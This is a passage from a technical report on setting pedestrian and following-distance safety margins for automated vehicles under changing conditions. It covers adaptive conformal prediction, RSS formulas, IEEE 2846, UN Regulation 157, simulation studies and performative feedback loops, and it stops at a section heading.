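### Updating the margin while driving

Online updating requires neither a radius nor weights. Gibbs and Candès proposed the standard rule, known as adaptive conformal prediction, and Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to motion planning. The car keeps a working failure rate, d_t, and uses it in place of the intended rate d when it looks up the margin in the calibration data. After each case it applies:

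d_(t+1) = d_t + γ(d − f_t)

Here f_t is 1 if the road user left the predicted region and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size the developer chooses. With d = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a failure lowers the working rate by 0.0045, and a success raises it by 0.0005. If the working rate starts at 0.1, one failure widens the light-traffic margin by about 2 cm.

The long-run failure rate comes out right whatever people do. If d_t falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite, so no failure can occur and d_t rises again. If it reaches 1, the margin shrinks to nothing, failures follow, and d_t falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the rule over T cases gives:

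number of failures = dT + (d_1 − d_(T+1))/γ

The last term is bounded, so its share of all cases shrinks towards zero as T increases. After 10,000 cases with this step size, the failure rate must be within 1.8 percentage points of 10 percent. This holds without any assumption about exchangeability or the size of the shift.

Suppose the working rate is 0.1, which gives a margin of 1.15 m, and fog doubles the mean error to 1 m. The car now needs a margin of 2.30 m, which corresponds to a working rate of 0.01 in the clear-weather data. By the same equation, the working rate falls to 0.01 only after (0.1 − 0.01)/0.005 = 18 more failures than intended. These come mostly at the start, when about 32 percent of forecasts fail. On average, the failure rate takes about 77 cases to fall to 20 percent, and roughly 20 of those cases are failures instead of the intended 8. With one encounter every ten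 seconds, that takes 13 minutes.

When the fog lifts, the margin is too wide. The working rate takes at least 180 cases to climb back to 0.1, and during that time the car has 18 fewer failures than intended. The average over the whole drive is correct because the excess caution in clear weather offsets the excess failures in fog. The later caution does not help the pedestrians the car met in the first minutes of fog. Rahaman and colleagues object more generally that the guarantees of adaptive methods hold on average over time and do not ensure safety at each moment.

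A larger step size shortens the dangerous period but makes the margin erratic. With γ = 0.05, the car needs only about two extra failures to adapt to fog. In steady light traffic, however, a single failure widens the margin from 1.15 m to 1.45 m, a second in a row widens it to 2.30 m, and a third makes it infinite. The long-run guarantee depends on the car using that infinite margin, so it no longer holds if the planner caps the margin to keep the car moving.

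Because updating begins only after forecasts have failed, it suits gradual changes, such as slowly shifting local habits, better than a sudden fog bank.

### Choosing the radius

A robust margin protects people as soon as a shift begins, but only if its radius is large enough. The developer has to set that radius before the shift happens. Long and colleagues acknowledge that every shift-aware method they study requires the radius as an input and that none is free of assumptions. Researchers have estimated the radius, derived it from outside knowledge, or treated it as a design choice.

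Cauchois and colleagues use variation within the calibration data to estimate how much to widen the margin. Their method searches for the group of situations where coverage is lowest, among groups that contain at least a chosen share of the recordings, and widens the margin until coverage in that group reaches the target. One version searches along thousands of random directions in the data. A faster version fits a regression on half the recordings to predict the error from measured features, then searches the other half for the worst group along the direction in which the predicted error increases.

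In the fog example, the worst 10 percent of the recordings would be the 10 percent that come from fog. Covering 90 percent of the fog recordings requires a margin of 2.30 m, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.089 around the whole set of recordings. The margin also holds against any other shift within that radius, including changes in behaviour.

They tested the method on new photographs that other researchers had collected for two image recognition benchmarks by repeating the original procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 88 percent coverage instead of the intended 95 percent on one benchmark, and 80 percent instead of 90 percent on the other. The robust versions consistently covered more without much larger prediction sets, and how they estimated the radius made little difference. These results are encouraging because the shift was real and not designed to suit the method.

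The approach still assumes that future shifts will resemble variation the developer has already recorded. If the recordings contain no fog, the search cannot find it. Cauchois and colleagues call their method a heuristic and say that perhaps the most glaring open question is what level of robustness is right.

Outside knowledge can be firmer, as with the limit on reaction delay that gave the figure of 0.3 m. But a limit that covers everything a person might do is too wide to be useful. A pedestrian who stops instead of walking on at 1.5 m/s will be 7.5 m from the forecast position after five seconds. A car that added 7.5 m to every margin could hardly enter a busy street, and even much smaller additions can leave the car and the people around it waiting for each other.

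Zhao and colleagues treat the radius as a design choice, as is common in robust control, where engineers design systems to tolerate a chosen amount of error in their models. Coverage is then guaranteed to be at least 90 percent for every shift up to the chosen size, but not for larger ones. A developer can also start with a margin and calculate which shifts it tolerates. In light traffic, a 1.5 m margin keeps 90 percent coverage if KL divergence is at most 0.021, if total variation is at most 5 percentage points, or if no error grows by more than 35 cm. The last condition is the easiest for an engineer or regulator to compare with observed behaviour.

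A conditional guarantee does not establish that its condition will hold. Long and colleagues illustrate the risk using an existing set of photographs with added noise, motion blur or artificial fog at five strengths. This tests degraded sensing, not changed behaviour. They chose a Lévy-Prokhorov radius to suit the mildest strength and used it throughout. Their strongest conformal method met its guarantee at the two mildest strengths for all three effects, then gradually lost coverage as the images got worse. Ordinary coverage under noise fell from 87 percent at the mildest strength to 50 percent at the worst.

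A smaller shift needs a smaller radius, so developers can also try to bring the calibration data closer to the new conditions. Rahaman and colleagues do this by generating synthetic data for the traffic density the car observes, but they still need a radius to cover the remaining difference between the synthetic data and real traffic.

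## Safe-distance formulas and the driving behaviour they assume

A developer can also set a distance without recording forecast errors. The developer assumes limits on how other road users will move, then calculates the gap that prevents a collision even if someone reaches those limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets out the best-known rule of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

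*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes safe-distance rules to avoid relying on statistics to show that a car is safe. It estimates that human driving in the US causes a fatality about once in a million hours, and assumes the public would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. For a failure rate of one in a billion, conformal prediction would need about a billion calibration cases.

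### The following distance, term by term

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane and the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, then brakes until both have stopped. The smallest safe gap between them is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while responding and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

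Take both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking by the car ahead of 8 m/s²:

1. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 1 = 20 m at its original speed.
2. Accelerating throughout that second adds ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 m.
3. The rear car is now travelling at 22 m/s and needs 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 m to stop.
4. The front car moves forward 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m before it stops, which reduces the gap needed.

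The safe gap is therefore 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

Both cars brake less well on a wet road. If the rear car brakes at 2.5 m/s² and the front car at 5 m/s², the rear car's braking distance grows by 36.3 m and the front car's by only 15 m, so the safe gap rises to 77.8 m. A rear car that kept its dry-road gap would be 21.3 m too close. In the worst case it would hit the stopped front car at about 10 m/s (37 km/h), even if nobody's driving habits had changed.

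If fog delays the car's detection of braking and raises its response time to 1.5 s, the safe gap grows to 73.4 m. Fog may also change how people drive, but this affects the formula only when someone ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s².

The formula covers one emergency. To cover a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a rule for what the car must do when the gap becomes too small, and prove by induction that it never hits the car in front:

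1. The car starts moving only when its gap is safe.
2. Before any collision, the gap must first become unsafe.
3. From that moment, the car may accelerate by at most a for the response time. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the formula, it cannot hit the car in front during this time.
4. The car is then at a safe gap or standing still, and the argument starts again.

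*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a second one for cars approaching head-on in the same lane, where both drivers have to brake. If each travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² after the same response, the safe gap is 163 m. This guarantee fails if the other driver brakes more gently than assumed, whereas the rule for following another car fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed.

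### A guarantee that depends on limits

The 56.5 m gap is enough whenever the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² or less, no matter how often drivers do so. If typical braking rose from 2 to 3 m/s², the formula's guarantee would still hold, but forecasts based on old recordings could get worse and a conformal margin could lose coverage.

Suppose that one driver in 1,000 starts braking at 10 m/s² and everyone else drives as before. The average barely changes, and the coverage of a 90 percent margin falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the safe gap behind that driver is 61.5 m, so the formula no longer guarantees safety there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in this case, and that a car cannot know exactly how hard the one ahead can brake.

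A broken limit does not necessarily cause a crash, because the formula also assumes worst-case behaviour from the car itself. If the car merely holds its speed while responding, 56.5 m is enough even when the driver ahead brakes at 14.8 m/s², which is more than ordinary road tyres can achieve, but the car would need 70 m if the one ahead hit something and stopped instantly.

The formula also doesn't give the probability that someone will exceed the limit. A developer who wants to estimate it needs recordings, and so faces distribution shift again, this time for the rarest events. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 emergency stops exceed 8 m/s², the developer would need about 3,000 independent recorded stops, none of them above 8 m/s².

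RSS is meant to ensure only that the car never causes a collision, not that it is never in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot prevent a neighbour from swerving into it. In conformal coverage, by contrast, a wrong forecast counts as a failure whether or not the other driver was at fault.

### Fitting the limits to local driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the formula's parameter values, and note that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Researchers have also fitted the values to naturalistic driving data, which come from instrumented cars in everyday use. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021), a Los Angeles study, used optimization to find values that describe both safe and safety-critical driving, without needing many recorded collisions.

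Studies in Shanghai found the original rule too cautious. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tested original and modified versions on 6,146 recorded episodes of one car following another, 223 of them safety-critical. Among other changes, a later study from the same project, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), replaced the formula's assumption of maximum acceleration to make the rule less cautious without affecting safety.

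Limiting the car's own acceleration during the response time is a sensible way to shorten the safe gap, because a developer can enforce the limit in software. If the car never accelerates while responding, the gap in the example falls from 56.5 to 45 m, with no new assumption about other people. A developer can also test the response time and the car's own braking. In the rule for following another car, only the braking limit for the car ahead depends on another driver.

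Fitting that limit to local data is riskier. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) explains that ordinary calibration of a driving model finds the values that bring simulated behaviour closest to observed behaviour. Those values describe typical drivers, and only roughly. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Expressways for Chinese Drivers*, the best of five models still had a validation error of 24 percent. A safe-distance formula instead needs the hardest braking a driver might use, which may be missing from the recordings.

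*SafeCast* (2025), a forecasting model with RSS built into its training, uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways. It estimates limits on acceleration and braking from the past motion of nearby vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. But a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard a moment later.

The table shows how much the distance depends on these choices. Both cars travel at 20 m/s in every row. The last two rows use values from a United Nations regulation.

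| Assumptions | Response time | Acceleration while responding | Own braking | Braking by car ahead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Wet road | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 77.8 m |
| Faster response | 0.8 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50.0 m |
| Lower limit for car ahead | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Car ahead stops dead | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 81.5 m |
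| UN values, comfortable braking | 0.75 s | none | 4 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 38.4 m, including 2 m at standstill |
| UN values, hardest braking | 0.75 s | none | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 19.8 m |

### How IEEE 2846 defines foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846, a standard issued in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users in a set of common driving scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that these assumptions concern kinematic properties such as speed and acceleration. For example, the standard requires a developer to consider how hard the car ahead might brake, but does not set a value.

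Two newer documents extend IEEE 2846. According to an IEEE status report (2026), the amendment IEEE 2846a, published in May 2026, adds scenarios and road users. IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives practical steps for applying the standard, including ways to choose and validate values for each assumption. IEEE cautions that following these steps does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

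Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia are among the eight voting members of the IEEE working group. Their involvement shows that the industry takes such assumptions seriously, but it doesn't show that any fleet uses RSS to calculate safe distances.

### The numbers in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does set numbers, but only for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h and permit lane changes. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and several provisions make this more specific:

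- Up to 60 km/h, a car must keep a minimum time gap that rises with speed, from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, or 26.7 m. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply.
- The system must avoid a slower car that cuts in, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s and the time-to-collision exceeds a threshold. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m.
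- At up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Someone running across the road is outside this case.
- Before a lane change, if the system detects nobody approaching from behind, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond its sensor range. That vehicle's assumed speed is 30 km/h over the limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

The lane-change rule would cover a driver going 10 mph (16 km/h) over the limit, as more drivers did in Virginia during the lockdown, but not one going 40 km/h over. The time gaps are the same on wet and dry roads, although a separate provision requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather.

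To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. In the first, the driver waits until the other car has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes a fixed 1.15 s to perceive and respond, and brakes only if the time-to-collision is below 2 s. In the second, the driver predicts whether the two paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger. This second model uses a formula much like the RSS one, with the values in the last two rows of the table. These values describe a benchmark driver, and the regulation does not require a car to use them to set its gap.

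Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving, in which another car had cut in abruptly. They replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

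The fixed-delay model crashed in three cases, all cut-ins with a fairly high sideways speed. In the 34 cases where it braked, it typically did so 0.5 s later than the human. The path-predicting model avoided every crash but typically braked 0.7 s earlier than the human, and once reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent enough and the second is too careful.

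The comparison favours the human drivers because, by definition, they avoided contact in every near-crash. The researchers also left out cases where the driver was distracted or steered away. Even so, a model that crashes where attentive drivers did not is a poor standard for deciding which crashes are preventable.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2025 proposal to supplement the current version of the regulation. Under another proposal, from April 2026, authorities in other countries where a system can operate would have 30 days to comment before it is approved, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). Their comments could help the approving country account for local driving conditions it has not considered.

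A broader regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved it in June 2026 and that it requires these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July started a six-month period for objections, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

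### Cautious gaps and local risk

At 20 m/s, a gap of 56.5 m is 2.8 s of driving, compared with the mean of 2.0 s that Thiemann and colleagues measured in free-flowing California traffic. Other drivers may move into the extra room. If a 4.5 m long car enters the middle of the gap at the same speed, about 26 m remains in front of the automated car. To restore 56.5 m, the automated car has to drop back about 30 m, which takes 15 s if it travels 2 m/s slower than the traffic. Another driver could pull in during that time, and the cars behind also have to slow down.

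The automated car's gap is unsafe by its own formula for much of those 15 s, even though another driver caused it by cutting in. A more cautious setting could therefore leave the car at an unsafe gap more often, if enough drivers cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn more broadly that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

A self-driving car that matches local habits avoids some of these cut-ins but takes the same risks as local drivers. For example, following at a time gap of 1 s is safe only if both cars brake equally hard and the one behind responds within 1 s. People who follow this closely usually avoid a crash because the car ahead seldom makes an emergency stop, so recordings of their driving would make the habit look safer than it is.

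A developer might likewise find that no recorded driver in a city braked harder than 6 m/s² and lower the limit to that value, which shrinks the gap from 56.5 to 48.2 m. If a driver ahead does brake at 8 m/s², the automated car could hit the stopped car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) in the worst case.

Guidance proposed for the new UN regulation leaves manufacturers to deal with this conflict. They should explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver while "accounting for national specificities", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A manufacturer could cite this, along with separate guidance on unreasonable disruption of traffic, to justify short gaps in a city where drivers follow closely. It would be safer to adapt the car's acceleration and lane changes to local driving but base the braking limit on how hard vehicles can physically brake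 on that road surface.

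## A simulation test of margins under changed surroundings

Rahaman and colleagues propose recalculating a conformal margin while the car drives, using synthetic errors that match its current surroundings. They tested the idea in a simple simulation with two moving obstacles.

### From a condition variable to a margin

The method treats behaviour as a family of distributions and uses a condition variable to pick the one that applies. The car repeats four steps:

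1. It watches the road users around it for a short time and calculates the condition variable.
2. A generative model, trained on data from several conditions, produces several hundred synthetic forecast errors for that value.
3. The car computes an ordinary conformal margin from the synthetic errors, then widens it to allow for the difference between synthetic and real errors.
4. The planner finds a path that respects the widened margin and carries out the first command.

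The generative model is a conditional diffusion model. During training, the software adds random noise to each recorded error in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new error, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The network also receives the condition variable, so it can generate different errors for different surroundings. In this version, a separate network first estimates the average error for each condition, and the diffusion model learns how individual errors vary around that average.

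Synthetic data can greatly reduce how much a margin must be widened. In the running example, a margin set in light traffic needs another 46 cm to cover 90 percent of cases in dense traffic. Suppose a model generates errors for dense traffic with a mean of 0.68 m, when the true mean is 0.7 m. A margin set from these synthetic errors is 1.57 m and covers 89.3 percent of cases, so adding 5 cm restores 90 percent coverage.

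Rahaman and colleagues could have generated whole trajectories and run the predictor on them, but that takes too long for a moving car. Generating errors directly is faster, but the model produces each error separately, for one obstacle, one moment and one look-ahead time, while the score for a run is its largest error. Suppose a run has ten errors, each exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.5 m. A 90 percent margin is 1.15 m if one wrong guess makes all ten equal, and 2.28 m if they are independent. A model can therefore get each error right on average and still give the wrong margin if it doesn't reproduce how errors occur together.

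### Two obstacles in a corridor

The experiment used ORCA, a simulator in which each agent adjusts its velocity to avoid the others. Lindemann and colleagues had used it to simulate their three pedestrians. The car starts in the right lane of a two-lane corridor and has to reach a goal. One obstacle comes towards it in the same lane, and a second moves along the left lane.

In the original calibration data, both obstacles head almost straight down their lanes, with goals at most 1.5 cm to either side (taking the simulator's units as metres). In the first of ten test environments, each obstacle's goal lies 44 to 47 cm towards the other lane. Each later environment adds 3 cm, reaching 71 to 74 cm in the tenth. Speeds also rise slightly, from 0.5–1.0 m/s to 0.55–1.05 m/s.

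The diffusion model was trained on the even-numbered environments and tested on the odd-numbered ones. The condition variable was the average sideways speed of the two obstacles, regardless of direction.

Rahaman and colleagues compared four ways of setting the margin, all with a 90 percent target. They tested each with a single plan for the whole run and with replanning at every step.

| Calibration errors | Widening | Single plan | With replanning |
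|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed old data | None | Frequent safety violations | Fewer collisions, even where coverage was poor |
| Synthetic | None | Some safety violations | Fewer collisions, even where coverage was poor |
| Synthetic | Radius estimated from test data | Target coverage, almost no violations | Target coverage, almost no violations |
| Synthetic | Radius calculated from the diffusion model's error | Target coverage, almost no violations | Target coverage, almost no violations |

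Collisions happened only when an obstacle strayed far outside its predicted region. Replanning prevented many collisions, so a test that used replanning and counted only collisions could have missed that the old margin had lost its coverage. The paper presents these results in a chart and doesn't state the number of runs or collisions, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

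### What the experiment supports

The experiment gives good evidence that a margin can fail when obstacles start moving differently, and that synthetic errors without any widening are not reliable enough. It gives much weaker evidence about traffic density, visibility or social norms, the causes of shift that Rahaman and colleagues name, because it changed only speeds and goals. The corridor always held two obstacles, and nobody's view was obstructed.

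The condition variable, sideways speed, was also unusually informative because it directly measured the behaviour that had changed, whereas density or fog would be only indirect evidence of how people might behave. A trajectory predictor that tracks sideways movement could use the same information to improve its forecast without changing the margin.

The unseen environments were close to the trained ones. Environments 3, 5, 7 and 9 each lie between two that the model had trained on, and their goals are at most 1.5 cm from a trained range. Environment 1 lies outside the trained environments, but by at most 3 cm. By contrast, the goals move by about 45 cm between the old calibration data and environment 1, which is more than the distance from environment 1 to environment 10. The fixed margin was therefore tested under a much larger shift than the diffusion model was. A fairer test of generalization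 would train the model on the first five environments and test it on the last five.

The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of keeping the old data and widening the margin enough to cover the new environments. Zhao and colleagues had already widened margins using a single fixed dataset. Rahaman and colleagues argue that this can make the planner too cautious. That may well be true here, but none of their four cases tests it. They describe their own margins as not overly conservative, but support this with an illustration of one run and report neither margin sizes nor travel times.

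A margin's size matters because broader calibration data can restore coverage simply by making the margin very large. In *ELLIPSE* (2026), a study of predicted waypoints for robots, adding artificially altered data to one baseline model's calibration set improved coverage significantly but made the predicted regions much larger. The same model calibrated on clean data had the smallest regions and the worst coverage.

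### Weaknesses in the radius

Both robust versions need errors from the condition the car is driving in. One estimates the radius directly from them. The other uses them to check how well the diffusion model predicts noise, then converts the result into a limit on the distance between synthetic and real errors. For a condition without data, Rahaman and colleagues propose pooling data from the most similar known conditions. This is reasonable when behaviour changes smoothly, as it did in the corridor, but it would fail at a threshold, such as the point where free-flowing traffic turns into a jam.

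The proof for the calculated radius also has a gap. The formula limits the Wasserstein-2 distance, but the planner adds the result to the margin as if it were a Wasserstein-infinity distance. A small Wasserstein-2 distance allows a few errors to grow a lot. In the light-traffic example, a shift with a Wasserstein-2 distance of 10 cm can raise the 90th-percentile error by as much as 58 cm. Adding only 10 cm to the 1.15 m margin could then leave coverage as low as 80 percent.

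That worst case requires a shift concentrated on errors near the margin, and coverage in the corridor did hold. The gap seems repairable, because a limit on Wasserstein-2 distance also limits how many errors can grow by more than a given amount. But a valid correction would be larger. The calculation also drops a term that is negligible only when the diffusion steps are small enough, and it estimates a constant from random samples, which may miss the largest value.

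### Half a second per step

Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, the total stayed under 0.5 s, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough because it is below their limit of 1 s. However, the simulation advances in steps of 0.125 s, so a computation that takes close to 0.5 s would finish about four steps late. A car at 10 m/s would have moved about 5 m by then.

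A faster processor would help, and so would computing the margins in advance. The synthetic errors depend on the condition variable, the time, the look-ahead and the obstacle, but not on exact positions. A developer could therefore store a table of margins for a range of conditions, and the car would only have to look one up.

### When the condition variable is misread

Rahaman and colleagues found that the synthetic errors matched the real ones best when the model received the correct value of the condition variable. The Wasserstein-2 distance between the two sets of errors grew as the value moved away from the correct one. The researchers did not test how a wrong value affects coverage or collisions.

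In the corridor, a car could easily misread the condition variable. An obstacle that walks 20 m at 0.8 m/s while drifting 45 cm sideways has a sideways speed of about 2 cm/s, and neighbouring environments differ by only about 1 mm/s. If a sensor measures each position with a random error of 1 cm, dividing the change between two readings by 0.125 s gives a false sideways speed averaging about 9 cm/s, several times the real one. Observing for longer would not remove this error, because the condition variable ignores direction and so the errors cannot cancel. The car would have to smooth the positions first, or the developer would have to train the model on equally noisy readings.

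Forward speed can also confound the reading. If obstacles walk straight to their goals, one moving at 1.05 m/s in the first environment moves sideways faster than one moving at 0.55 m/s in the tenth. But Rahaman and colleagues report that the ranges of the condition variable hardly overlap between environments, so the simulated obstacles may not have walked in straight lines.

The effect of misreading traffic density depends on whether the car reads it as too low or too high. Suppose the mean forecast error rises steadily with density, from 0.5 m in light traffic to 0.7 m in dense traffic. A car in dense traffic that reads the density as halfway between the two uses a margin of 1.38 m, which covers 86 percent of cases. A car in light traffic that reads it as dense uses a margin of 1.61 m, which covers 96 percent, so the car is safer than intended but slower.

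*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of a margin that was too large. Its regions, meant to cover 90 percent of cases, were calibrated on nuScenes vehicles moving below 5 m/s. They covered 99.8 percent of faster vehicles, whose paths were easier to predict. The paper concludes that a change in speed never lowers coverage, but it reports only the change from slow to fast vehicles. If errors in both groups were exponentially distributed, regions calibrated on the fast vehicles would cover only about 57 percent of the slow ones.

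### When it omits the cause that matters

A car can also measure the condition variable perfectly and still choose the wrong margin because something else has changed. For example, people kept driving fast after the 2020 lockdowns ended. *When Shift Happens* (2025) explains why such cases are hard to correct. If an unobserved cause influences both the system's inputs and what happens next, a change in that cause can produce a covariate shift and a concept shift at the same time.

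Widening the margin helps only if the radius allows for the omitted cause. In the corridor, the radius had to cover little more than the diffusion model's own error. On a road, it would also have to cover tired drivers, a local festival or a new habit of cutting in front of robotaxis, and comparing synthetic errors with old recordings can't show how large those effects are. Ai and Ren (2024) divide the problem similarly in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*. They reweight old data to correct for the shift they can measure, then use a robust radius to guard against changes in how outcomes depend on the measured variables.

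A condition variable is useful only if it separates cases with small errors from cases with large ones. In the nuScenes tests by Long and colleagues, whether a vehicle was turning would have separated them far better than which city it was in, but a self-driving car often can't detect a turn until it has begun. Social norms are even harder to measure. A car can count vehicles and estimate visibility, but it can't directly measure how willing local drivers are to give way.

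A developer may not need a diffusion model if there are only a few clear categories. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) calibrated each type of driving scenario separately and achieved coverage very close to its targets. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers the effect of weather on sensing, specifically object detection, notes that calibrating by group needs only a weather label for each image. But five levels each of density, visibility and willingness to give way make 125 combinations, and many would have few recordings. A diffusion model can fill these gaps by interpolation, but people may not behave as it predicts.

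### Related tests in CARLA

Two 2026 studies use the CARLA simulator, which is much richer than the corridor. They address two weaknesses of the corridor method: it is hard to isolate a cause, and someone has to choose the condition variable by hand. Neither study tests the method itself.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 pairs of simulated routes that share the same location and traffic but differ in one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned driving systems, the success rate was on average 22.8 percent lower on the changed routes. The largest drops came where a system had to do something new, such as wait behind people walking on the road. One system received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, yet its success rate still fell from 85 to 58 percent, so poor sensing can't explain its failures. The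 same design could test a margin by changing only traffic density. Testing fog would take more work, because adding fog automatically changes the camera image, but simulated drivers change their behavior only if someone programs them to.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) use camera images instead of a chosen condition variable in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor examines an image with the planned path drawn on it and raises an alarm if the path looks likely to cause a collision within 2.5 s. It sets the alarm threshold from calibration cases, giving more weight to those whose images are similar to the current one. They tested the monitor with two vision-language models on scenarios from three Fail2Drive categories that were absent from the calibration data, aiming to catch 90 percent of dangerous paths.

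| Threshold | Dangerous paths caught | False alarms on safe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every scene | 77.5% and 80.5% | 27.7% and 30.4% |
| Adjusted to similar scenes | 89.6% and 88.4% | 51.8% and 44.5% |

The adjusted threshold came close to the target, but a car with false alarms on about half of its safe paths would make slow progress. A more sensitive threshold for every scene would also have caught more dangerous paths and raised more false alarms, so the researchers would need to compare the two methods at the same false-alarm rate to show that the adjustment itself helps. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 40,455 images, including those for calibration, came from 90 simulated drives through 30 scenarios, and successive images from one drive are nearly identical.

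## Simulation tests in which people react to the car's own margin

In the corridor simulation, the researchers changed the obstacles' behaviour directly. In an interaction-driven shift, people change their behaviour in response to the car's new margin, so the recordings used to set that margin become outdated. Recalibrating on new recordings changes the margin again, so the problem can return with every software release.

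### A margin that changes the errors it covers

Suppose pedestrians step aside when the car passes close by, and the trajectory predictor doesn't expect this. If the car drives with no margin, covering 90 percent of the forecast errors would take 1.40 m. Each metre of margin keeps the car farther away and reduces the required margin by 0.5 m. The figures are invented. A developer who recalibrates after every release would get this sequence:

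| Release | Margin in use | Margin needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 1.40 m |
| 2 | 1.40 m | 0.70 m |
| 3 | 0.70 m | 1.05 m |
| 4 | 1.05 m | 0.88 m |
| 5 | 0.88 m | 0.96 m |

The margin alternates between too wide and too narrow, by less each time, and settles at 0.93 m. If each metre of margin instead reduced the required margin by 1.2 m, the margin would alternate between 0 and 1.40 m from one release to the next. A stable margin of 0.64 m would still exist, but this procedure would never reach it.

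*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops the general theory of such loops. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Traffic forecasts are one example, because drivers may avoid a road where a navigation service predicts a jam and so leave it clear. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes, and if the measure of prediction error is sufficiently smooth and curved. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can cycle.

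*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to a stable model that is the worst one available. In traffic, there could be two stable margins. Pedestrians might step out freely in front of a cautious car, which would then need its wide margin, but wait for a brisk car, which would need only a narrow one. Recalibration would converge to whichever margin the developer started near.

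Strong feedback also limits what any method can guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure feedback by L, the largest change in the data distribution, in total variation distance, that a unit change in the predictor can cause. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every possible environment, except by returning a region that excludes nothing. Their proof uses two environments that produce nearly identical data under any given predictor but settle at opposite outcomes. With limited data, a method can't distinguish them and has to allow for both. If L is below 1, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as many cases as no feedback, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as many. This is a worst-case result, so a particular street could be easier.

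### Recalibrating until the margin settles

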